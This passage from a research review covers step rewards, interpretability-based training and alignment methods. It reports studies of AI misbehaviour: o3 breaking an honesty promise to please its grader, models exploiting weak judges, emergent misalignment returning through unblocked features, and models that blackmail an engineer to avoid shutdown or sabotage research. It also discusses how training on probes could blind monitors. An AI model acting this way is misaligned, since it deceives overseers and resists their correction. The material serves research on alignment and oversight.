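| Process reward model, raw automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Same, with repaired solutions discounted | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Same, with repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Most common of the eight answers | – | 75.8% |
| One answer, no choosing | – | 72.7% |

Using the raw labels to choose answers gave worse results than taking a single answer. The labels mostly made the reward model too lenient. On grade-school problems, it accepted 93% of the sound solutions but found the first wrong step in only 33% of the flawed ones. The full method raised the second figure to 66%, but choosing answers with the repaired reward model still worked no better than a simple vote among the eight answers. Relabelling could also go wrong in other settings, because a mistake that the reward model makes consistently would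 spread to the labels instead of disappearing.

### Why outcome rewards became the default

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, attribute language models' recent surge in reasoning ability largely to reinforcement learning with rewards for final answers. They say the use of step rewards has been limited because reliable human labels are so expensive that process reward models cover only narrow subjects, and because automatic labels contain errors that mislead training. Rewards for final answers in mathematics and code avoid both problems, as long as the checker is sound.

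This still seems to be the usual practice in late 2026. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe process reward models as a key component for training and for choosing answers, but costly to build. These researchers work outside the leading laboratories, which may use step grading in ways they haven't published.

Outcome rewards have a weakness on hard problems. In a common form of this training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and each counts according to how much better it did than the others:

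advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight solutions are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if the only error in one solution was in its last line.

Zhang and colleagues try to solve this with step feedback that isn't used as a reward. A second model reads the failed solution, identifies the first wrong step and explains the mistake. The first model then tries again from that step or an earlier one, and training rewards only correct final answers. If the explanation is wrong and all the new attempts fail, their advantages are zero, so the bad advice does no harm. Zhang and colleagues report significantly better results than with outcome rewards alone or with step scores. Treating step feedback as advice therefore looks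 like a good option when nobody can guarantee its quality.

### Checking the steps with a program

Step feedback is much more reliable if a program can check the steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, where a strong engine can check nearly every claim about a position.

They first trained language models on 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis considers three moves and states, among other things, whether the move captures a piece, how likely it is to win and how the game might continue. The fixed format lets a program find each claim and compare it with the engine's result. A stated chance of winning, for example, earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, half credit if it is about five points off and nothing beyond ten. The reward during reinforcement learning is

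reward = correct format + quality of the chosen move + weighted average of the credits for claims,

with more weight on the kinds of claims that the model still gets wrong. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

| Training | Found the best move | Average error in chance of winning | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example analyses only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
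| Then rewards for the move | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewards for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding only the move improved the model's play but made its analysis worse. For a second model, based on Llama, the share of moves consistent with its own analysis (last column) fell to 31.2%. Rewarding the claims prevented this, but it barely changed how often either model found the best move.

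The last two columns measure things that the new method rewards directly, so improvement there is unsurprising. Error size also depends partly on omissions, since a missing estimate counts as an error of 100 points. Kim and colleagues therefore had other language models grade the analyses for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. They also trained a version using grades from a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of the program's checks.

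| Rewards during training | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Move and GPT-4o-mini's grades | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Move and program checks | 3.42 | 3.50 |

Training on GPT-4o-mini's grades gave worse analyses than not rewarding the analysis at all. The model learned to write informal "thinking-out-loud" text, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge mistook this style for careful reasoning. The judge also added about 25% to the training time, compared with about 3% for the program checks. A stronger judge might do better, since GPT-4o-mini is a weak one, and a chatbot also learned to exploit it in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with rubrics. Some of the advantage of the program checks may also come from the example analyses, because the model rewarded only for the move had not trained on them.

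Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small model on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding the intermediate arithmetic barely changed the share of right answers, from 76.0% to 76.3%, but raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%.

A program that checks arithmetic can miss bad reasoning. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then correctly multiplied 6 by 2. The sentence is nonsense, but the calculation and the final answer are right.

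### Mixing step rewards and outcome rewards

Step rewards can also improve final answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares five mixtures of rewards for training a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. A program gave the model credit for each step that matched a calculation in the reference solution. For three of the mixtures, the researchers also judged whether the reasoning was valid on 45 test questions.

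| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | – |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | – |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

Training on steps alone gave almost ten percentage points more correct answers than training on outcomes alone. In their summary, the researchers also credit it with more valid reasoning, but their figures show that it produced the least valid reasoning of the three mixtures. With only 45 questions, the difference from outcome rewards (10 valid solutions against 18) could be due to chance, but the difference from the 90% mixture (10 against 27) is much too large for that.

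The reward for steps may have encouraged padding, because it was the share of steps that were correct, with a penalty only for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. If the reference has four steps and the model gets three out of four right, it earns 0.75. If repeated calculations count, writing two of the correct ones again raises this to five out of six, or 0.83, without a penalty. The model trained on steps alone wrote the longest solutions and often repeated or contradicted itself. A small reward for the final answer seems to have prevented most of this while lowering accuracy by less than three points.

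Step rewards improved the answers here but not in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the reason is not clear. Kim and colleagues' model already reached 76% with outcome rewards, whereas this one reached only 54%, so it may have had more to gain from extra guidance. The step rewards here also contained more information, because they were based on comparing the model's calculations with a complete human solution. Kim and colleagues' program only checked whether each calculation was correct.

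### Learning to grade steps from outcomes

People may not need to label steps to train a good step grader. Fan and colleagues trained a language model to read a solution, think about it, mark each step right or wrong, and then predict whether the answer is right. The model earned a reward of 1 if this prediction was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it marked the steps.

The step marks improved anyway. A four-billion-parameter model's F1 score on *ProcessBench* rose from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 solutions. An older process reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, but it started from a different model, so the gap doesn't fairly measure the value of human labels. In a better comparison, which used the same starting model throughout, Fan and colleagues' method raised the score from 63.8 to 77.7, while training on automatic step labels from sampled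 continuations gave 61.7.

They explain this with a bound from information theory. Let e be the share of solutions whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. Then

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(e) − H(outcome, given the steps),

where the left side is the information that the model's thoughts contain about which steps are right, and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of the solutions are right, the model can't tell which at first glance, and the correctness of the steps fully determines the outcome. A model that predicts 90% of outcomes correctly must then have thoughts containing at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

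However, the bound guarantees very little. A thought containing only "there is a mistake somewhere" would satisfy it, whereas identifying one step out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information. The benchmark results are therefore much better evidence than the theorem. The model scored 80.0 even on the hardest problem set, where about half of the solutions with correct answers contained a flawed step.

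The bound suggests that the method works less well when the steps don't determine the outcome. Fan and colleagues tested this on agents that search the web and use other tools, whose tasks can succeed despite a bad step. One model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, and another's fell on one of the four benchmarks.

### Corrected reasoning outside mathematics

In many fields, the steps can't be checked by a program or against a known answer, so experts have to correct them. Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, did this for medical literature reviews, in which researchers decide from titles and abstracts which studies to include. A language model screened 3,833 articles and explained its decisions, 1,346 of which differed from the experts' verified decisions. For each of these, an expert wrote a correction of the model's reasoning. The team then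 trained a smaller model on the explanations and corrections. They report that it performed competitively and was more likely to keep ambiguous studies for a person to check.

A side benefit of writing the corrections was that the experts changed the original decision in 114 cases. But expert reasons can be unsuitable for training. Agarwal and colleagues describe an earlier system that learned to give reasons for excluding studies and then screened worse than one trained on decisions alone. Its developers partly blamed reasons that relied on a study's full text, when the model saw only the abstract. This is similar to the problem with the abacus, where the learner can't reproduce the teacher's steps.

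### Pleasing the grader

Any kind of reward could teach a model to do whatever the grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the model tries only to do what its developers want, the first copy should be more honest than the second.

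They applied this to two stages of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
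| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions sided with the grader, but the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap also grew in tests of coding style, though by different amounts on different tasks. This is good evidence that the training made the model more sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted. It doesn't show that rewarding outcomes instead of steps was the cause, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare the two.

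Uesato and colleagues argue that step feedback removes one incentive to manipulate the grader. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If an evaluator judges each action on its own merits, that action earns no reward for changing the users' wishes later. But a model can still learn to write steps that look good to the evaluator, as Kim and colleagues' chess model did when GPT-4o-mini graded its analysis. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with step rewards and one with outcome rewards, and giving both the test with the invented documents.

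## Experiments on features inside a language model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. To apply a feature label such as "gender should not influence the answer" to a language model, they look for something inside the model that represents gender. If they find it, a person can label it as irrelevant and a program can remove it. This is the closest equivalent, for language models, of marking "Tuesday" as irrelevant in an email filter.

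### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. The further the activation lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

A probe finds the direction for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The simplest probe computes

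P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights then point in the direction of the concept. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers shift the activation along the direction and check whether the output changes.

A probe is no help with a concept that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limitation. It is a small network that learns to rewrite every activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

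x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each v is the direction of one internal feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training penalises both the error and large values of f, so nearly all values of f end up at zero. In "She worked as a nurse", one feature might be active on "She" and another on "nurse". The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

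Rewriting activations in terms of features leaves some error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries with 64 features for every number in the activation, and the error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks and colleagues tested feature labels on short professional biographies. In their training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman so, as with the stamped X-rays, either profession or gender could explain every label. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

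Their method, SHIFT, went as follows:

1. They trained a classifier on the ambiguous biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.
2. They estimated how much the classifier's performance on those biographies would change if each internal feature were zero. Gradients gave an approximate answer for all the features without a separate test of each one. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
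3. They read the texts that activated each of these features and the words it made more likely, then judged whether it was relevant to the person's profession. They rejected 55 of the 67, including one that promoted words associated with women.
4. They set the 55 rejected features to zero.
5. They trained the classifier further on the same ambiguous biographies, to repair any damage.

The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender, where 50% is chance. The last column gives its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

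| Classifier | Matched profession | Matched gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ambiguous biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Sixty-seven judgements about features, with no additional output labels, made the classifier perform as well as one trained on balanced data. At a minute each, the judgements would take just over an hour.

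Human judgement also compared well with a program that had access to the balanced data and its gender labels. The program removed the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. This gave the same 88.5% accuracy overall, but only 62.9% on the worst group. Removing 55 neurons (the individual units of the network) instead of features gave an accuracy of 75.5%. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by hand as well, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

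### How much the biographies prove

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the task is too easy. An ordinary probe, trained on the biographies after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted, reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group. This is about the same as SHIFT, without any autoencoder. The comparison depends somewhat on the layer, since a probe on the layer that Marks and colleagues used reached only 86.5%. The post also reports that removing just the ten features closest to the input words gave 85.6%, so most of the benefit came from features that track particular words.

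A list of forbidden words would therefore have been enough. The post concludes only that this dataset can't show whether SHIFT is a good method. SHIFT also has an advantage that the dataset doesn't reveal. Someone deleting words must already know that gender is the problem, but a person reading through 67 features might discover a problem nobody suspected, such as the inverted colours in emergency-department X-rays.

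A more fundamental objection concerns classifiers that behave identically on all the data people can check. Suppose one classifier judges statements by whether they are true and another by whether well-informed people believe them. The two agree on every statement people can verify. If each relies on its own internal feature, the same texts will activate both features, and a person who names features by reading those texts can't tell which one to remove, so judging the features is as hard as judging the output.

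The biographies avoid this difficulty because a feature for "she" looks nothing like a feature for hospital work. Marks and colleagues also had help naming the features, because they used the Pile, a large general collection of text in which some nurses are men. They rightly stress that this added no labelled data, but people can still learn from unlabelled text what a feature responds to. A feature for female pronouns would probably have been recognisable from the ambiguous biographies alone, but subtler features might not be.

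### Blocking concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, in which the developer removes the unwanted concept during training so that the model can't learn to use it. They used it to counter unintended lessons such as gender bias. Mu and Chen (2026) adapted the idea to hospital notes in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*.

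Their models read a discharge note and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Only about 1,830 of the 49,832 notes belong to patients who did. A model can pick up on templates, separators and standard phrases, which reflect how a hospital writes its notes more than how ill the patient is. Mu and Chen froze the lower layers of each model and changed the activations that they pass on:

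new activation = activation − sum of f·v over the unwanted features.

The rest of each activation passes through unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The upper layers then train on the edited activations. A language model labelled each feature three times, and Mu and Chen removed a feature only if the model labelled it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation, unrelated to mortality, all three times.

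The table gives the AUC for one type of autoencoder. The middle column gives the result of deleting the artefacts from the text instead, a comparison that the biographies showed was needed.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from the text | Artefact features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
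| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Removing features beat deleting text in all four cases, though by very little in one of them. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four, by at most 0.026. With a second type of autoencoder, it did so in only two.

Mu and Chen also included a control that earlier work on marked evidence often lacked. They removed an equal number of features that did concern mortality, and the predictions got worse. The gains therefore don't come from interfering with training in general, as they did with random marks on photos. The control also tests badly wrong feature labels and suggests that they do real harm. Removing the template features was meant to help the models cope with another hospital's templates, but all the notes came from one institution, so the experiment doesn't show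 whether it would.

A developer can also start from a description in words. Lambert describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that a program extracts from a description of the trait alone. If the developer adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, the model can fit the data without moving in that direction itself, so it doesn't acquire the trait. Of these techniques, this comes closest to giving a language model a feature label in a single sentence.

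### When the blocked behaviour returns

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it misaligned on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. In *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), a chatbot trained to give incorrect financial advice also gave misaligned answers to 40% of unrelated test prompts, up from 0% before the training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to prevent this by blocking 20 internal features while still letting the chatbot learn the bad financial advice. This is a demanding test because the bad advice and the broader misalignment are so similar.

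An experiment, not a person, decided which features to block. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for features that made the original model misaligned when they strengthened them and made the misaligned model behave better when they weakened them. (For some features, it was the other way round.) During fine-tuning, they compared each feature with its strength in a frozen copy of the original model and added a penalty:

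penalty = λ × average of max(0, f_new − f_original)².

For features that weaken as misalignment grows, the two terms swap places. The penalty is zero until fine-tuning pushes a feature in the harmful direction, so it doesn't affect other learning.

The researchers found the 20 features using financial advice, then reused them for fine-tuning in six areas, including health, law and computer code. On average, misalignment fell by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, worked much less well or not at all. The method had a better trade-off than adding a trait's direction during training, as with persona vectors.

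However, misalignment gradually returned when the model trained for more passes through the data, even with a strong penalty. To find out why, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model while the chatbot wrote its answers. The misalignment disappeared, which showed that it still passed through that layer. A second search found new features there that could steer the model towards misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned to produce the same behaviour through unblocked features, much as an image classifier may switch from one shortcut to another.

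Mu and Chen's frozen layers may offer some protection against this, because layers that don't change can't learn to encode an artefact in a new way. The upper layers could still learn from traces of the artefact that the autoencoder missed.

### Probes as rewards

Researchers can also use a model's internal features to decide which answers to reward during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Rewarding factual accuracy takes a lot of work because somebody has to check every claim. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even when the claim is worded confidently.

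The researchers work for Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, which therefore has a commercial interest in showing that training on internal features works. The company announced a new funding round in February 2026, the same month the paper appeared.

They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter chatbot from Google, on questions that call for long factual answers. The procedure had four stages:

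1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the chatbot decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
3. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. The reward is this grade multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on these rewards.

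The labels for the probes' examples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger language model with web search, not from people. The chatbot's developers chose the concept, but the feedback concerns the quality of each response, unlike in SHIFT, where a person says which features should not count.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original chatbot. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained chatbot making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the chatbot was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. The system also wrote 32 versions of each response and used the probes to choose among them. With the same alarms and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original chatbot already produced about 30% fewer hallucinations.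 The 58% reduction is therefore much larger than what the probes achieved as rewards.

The trained chatbot made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Most of its scores on general benchmarks also hardly changed. Gemini both provided the training labels and judged the final results, so the evaluation could miss any mistake that Gemini makes consistently, although the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

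Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The $3,818 covers running the probes but seems to leave out the Gemini labels needed to train them. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web summary of the paper, gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole run of about 360 steps. The two figures are inconsistent, but both are far below the estimate for Gemini.

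Using Gemma itself as the judge would also have been inexpensive, but it worked less well. When the researchers had Gemma grade its own corrections in words, on a scale from 1 to 10, and used these grades to choose among 256 responses, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. The activations evidently contained information about the quality of a correction that Gemma's grades didn't reflect.

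### Errors in the labels of internal features

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so developers usually have a language model label them, and some of the labels will be wrong. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect a detector for toxic messages. In their method, GPT-4o-mini decides which features are relevant to toxicity. A program then finds relevant features that the training data lacks, and a language model writes new examples that activate them.

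Li and colleagues deliberately corrupted the features' labels and descriptions. Without the new examples, the detector scored 39.0 on a measure that summarises its precision at all levels of recall.

| Errors added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 |
| 10% of relevance labels flipped | 61.6 |
| 20% of relevance labels flipped | 59.7 |
| 20% of descriptions cut short | 61.8 |
| 20% of descriptions swapped with those of random features | 58.9 |

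Flipping a fifth of the relevance labels lowered the score by 2.9 points. Swapping descriptions did the most damage, lowering it by just under four points. These drops may be partly due to chance, because the original score has a reported uncertainty of 4.4 points. The amounts of error introduced are realistic. When two people checked samples of the features that GPT-4o-mini had called relevant, they agreed that 84% to 86% were relevant and that 4% to 6% were not. The rest were unclear, or the two disagreed about them.

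This is encouraging, but wrong labels do unusually little harm in this method. Wrongly treating a feature as relevant adds a few useless training examples, whereas a person using SHIFT who wrongly rejects a feature removes that evidence from every prediction the classifier makes. Li and colleagues also flipped labels at random and did not test consistent mistakes. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how much harm wrong labels do in SHIFT or in concept ablation.

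### Whether to train on internal features at all

One reason to give feedback on a model's internal features is that feedback on outputs can't distinguish an honest model from one that has learned to look honest. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* adds that a model in ordinary training learns everything in the data at once. Its example is a set of mathematics solutions written in pirate-speak, which teaches a model both to do mathematics and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to say "stop talking like a pirate" and have a program translate this into changes to the relevant features. It calls this "giving gradient descent a choice", where gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights.

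Opponents worry that training a model on an interpretability measurement will make the measurement unreliable. Interpretability could give developers an independent check on whether a model is safe, much as a test set checks what a model has learned. But if training rewards a model for satisfying a probe, the model may learn to satisfy the probe without changing its behaviour, and developers could then no longer rely on the probe to detect unsafe behaviour.

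Both sides can be right about the same training run. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers contain a false claim, and a probe detects 90% of these without any false alarms. Of 100 answers, it passes 50 sound ones and 5 false ones. If training leads the chatbot to write only the kinds of answer that pass, in the same proportions, the share of false answers drops from 50% to about 9%. But the probe now detects none of the false answers that remain, so a developer who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

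How quickly a probe fails also depends on how training uses it. If the gradient flows through the probe, the easiest way to improve the score may be to shift the activations slightly so that the probe misclassifies them. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original chatbot, which processed the responses of the chatbot being trained. The chatbot being trained could then raise its reward only by writing different text. Afterwards, the reward probes were just as good at choosing responses when they used the trained chatbot's activations, which suggests that training had left the relevant directions intact. The new text could still have misled the probes on both copies, but the lower hallucination rate measured by Gemini is evidence that most of the improvement was real. The researchers accept that more training could change this.

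In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, misalignment returned through other features while the penalty held down the 20 blocked ones. This supports the opponents, since anyone monitoring only those 20 would probably have missed it. Goodfire agrees that blocking a direction outright tends to fail, because the model still learns the behaviour from the data and expresses it in another way. Goodfire argues for methods that don't work against training like this.

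Goodfire calls the loss of an independent check "a real tension" and suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, and slower, more thorough ones could examine the finished model. The company describes this and other solutions as hypothetical for now. It also warns that if all the tools rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, a model that evades one of them may evade the others too.

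## Laboratory reports on teaching models the reasons for a rule

A label on a reasoning step applies to a single solution, and a rubric often applies to a single prompt, but developers can also write general principles and teach a model to reason from them. OpenAI sets out its principles in a Model Spec, and Anthropic in a constitution. Some statements in a document like this, such as "the prospect of being replaced should not influence what you do", resemble feature labels. But developers can also include the reasons for a rule, which might help the model with cases that nobody thought to list.

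Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce better training examples, and the final model learns only from those examples. More recent methods teach the model the principles themselves.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents the method the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models. OpenAI argues that ordinary safety training makes a model infer a policy from many labelled examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the policy's boundaries unclear. A model that has been taught the policy can instead check whether a request falls under it.

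OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The training then has two stages:

1. Imitation. The developers put the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). The model reasons about a request and answers it, and a reward model that can read the policy filters out poor results. The developers then delete the policy from the prompt and train the model on what remains, so it has to learn to recall the policy unaided.
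2. Reinforcement learning. The model answers new requests, and the same reward model scores the answers.

People wrote the policies but didn't have to label any answers or chains of thought for this training. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, recognises the cipher as a trick and refuses.

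OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. But those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

Later tests on open models were less favourable. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer got safe answers more than half the time.

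The unsafe answers seemed to come from what the models had learned before the safety training. Unsafe answers had activations more similar to the original model's than safe answers did. Choosing the least similar of the eight answers cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, while choosing at random made almost no difference. The method still helped after reinforcement learning, so the second stage hadn't removed the old behaviour either. But these models imitated a stronger model, while OpenAI's model learned from its own reasoning.

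### Good behaviour with better reasons

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. For example, an AI agent that discovered an engineer was about to shut it down might blackmail him over an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had pretrained both models (trained them on a huge general collection of text) before it published the dilemmas, so neither had read about the test.

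The researchers first tried training on dilemmas like those in the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined the unethical option. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's chat training worked even worse.

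For the next datasets, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the AI wrote its responses, then removed them before training. The best set of instructions described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The AI still declined the unethical option in every transcript, but now spent more effort on its ethical obligations. Training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

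| Training data | Size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Declines the unethical option | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Declines it with more ethical deliberation | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence in the study that reasons matter, because the transcripts behind both show the AI making the same decision. Repeating some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. But the plainer transcripts contain reasons too. In one, the AI calls itself "torn", weighs the dangers of a rival system and then rejects sabotage partly because it would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compares better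 reasons with worse ones, and some of the gain could come from other ways the instructions changed the responses.

### Advice to other people

The dataset in the last row of the table resembles the test much less. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one transcript, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold and instead suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

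Kutasov and colleagues report that this dataset was 28 times as efficient. That is consistent with comparing its 3 million tokens to the 85 million in the larger dilemma set, which reached the same misalignment rate. Both datasets contain ethical deliberation, so the figure measures the advantage of training on advice rather than on dilemmas that the AI faces itself, not the saving from adding reasons to bare decisions.

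The quality of the training responses mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each response under instructions to follow the constitution, then reread it alongside the relevant section and rewrote it to fit better. Kutasov and colleagues found that skipping the rewrite raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training. Skipping a similar revision of the users' questions raised it only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. The rewrite may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

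The researchers also ran an automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour than the three tests. Training on the dilemmas worked well on the tests but didn't reduce misalignment in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on the dilemmas, showed a similar pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas. Those two models also differ in other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is stronger evidence.

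More varied training data also improved generalisation, as well as reasons. In a separate experiment, the researchers took ordinary chats with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the AI didn't need, and varied the system prompts more. Reinforcement learning on these chats reduced misalignment in the tests somewhat faster than training on the originals did. The advice dataset covers a wide range of situations, so variety may explain part of its advantage over the dilemmas.

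### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude's earlier safety training had hardly covered work with tools, and that in the dilemmas the model therefore relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained models on invented documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration gives the AI's reasons.

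Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of them were specifically about blackmail. Anthropic's largest collections exceeded 300 million tokens, about a hundred times the size of the advice dataset. The results aren't directly comparable because the starting points and tests differ, but the advice dataset looks much more effective per token for this particular fault.

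Turning the same documents into questions and answers made them less effective at teaching the constitution. The researchers think this is because models have learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas chat data may only teach a model to make confident statements about itself. Even after training on documents, the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Opus 4.5.

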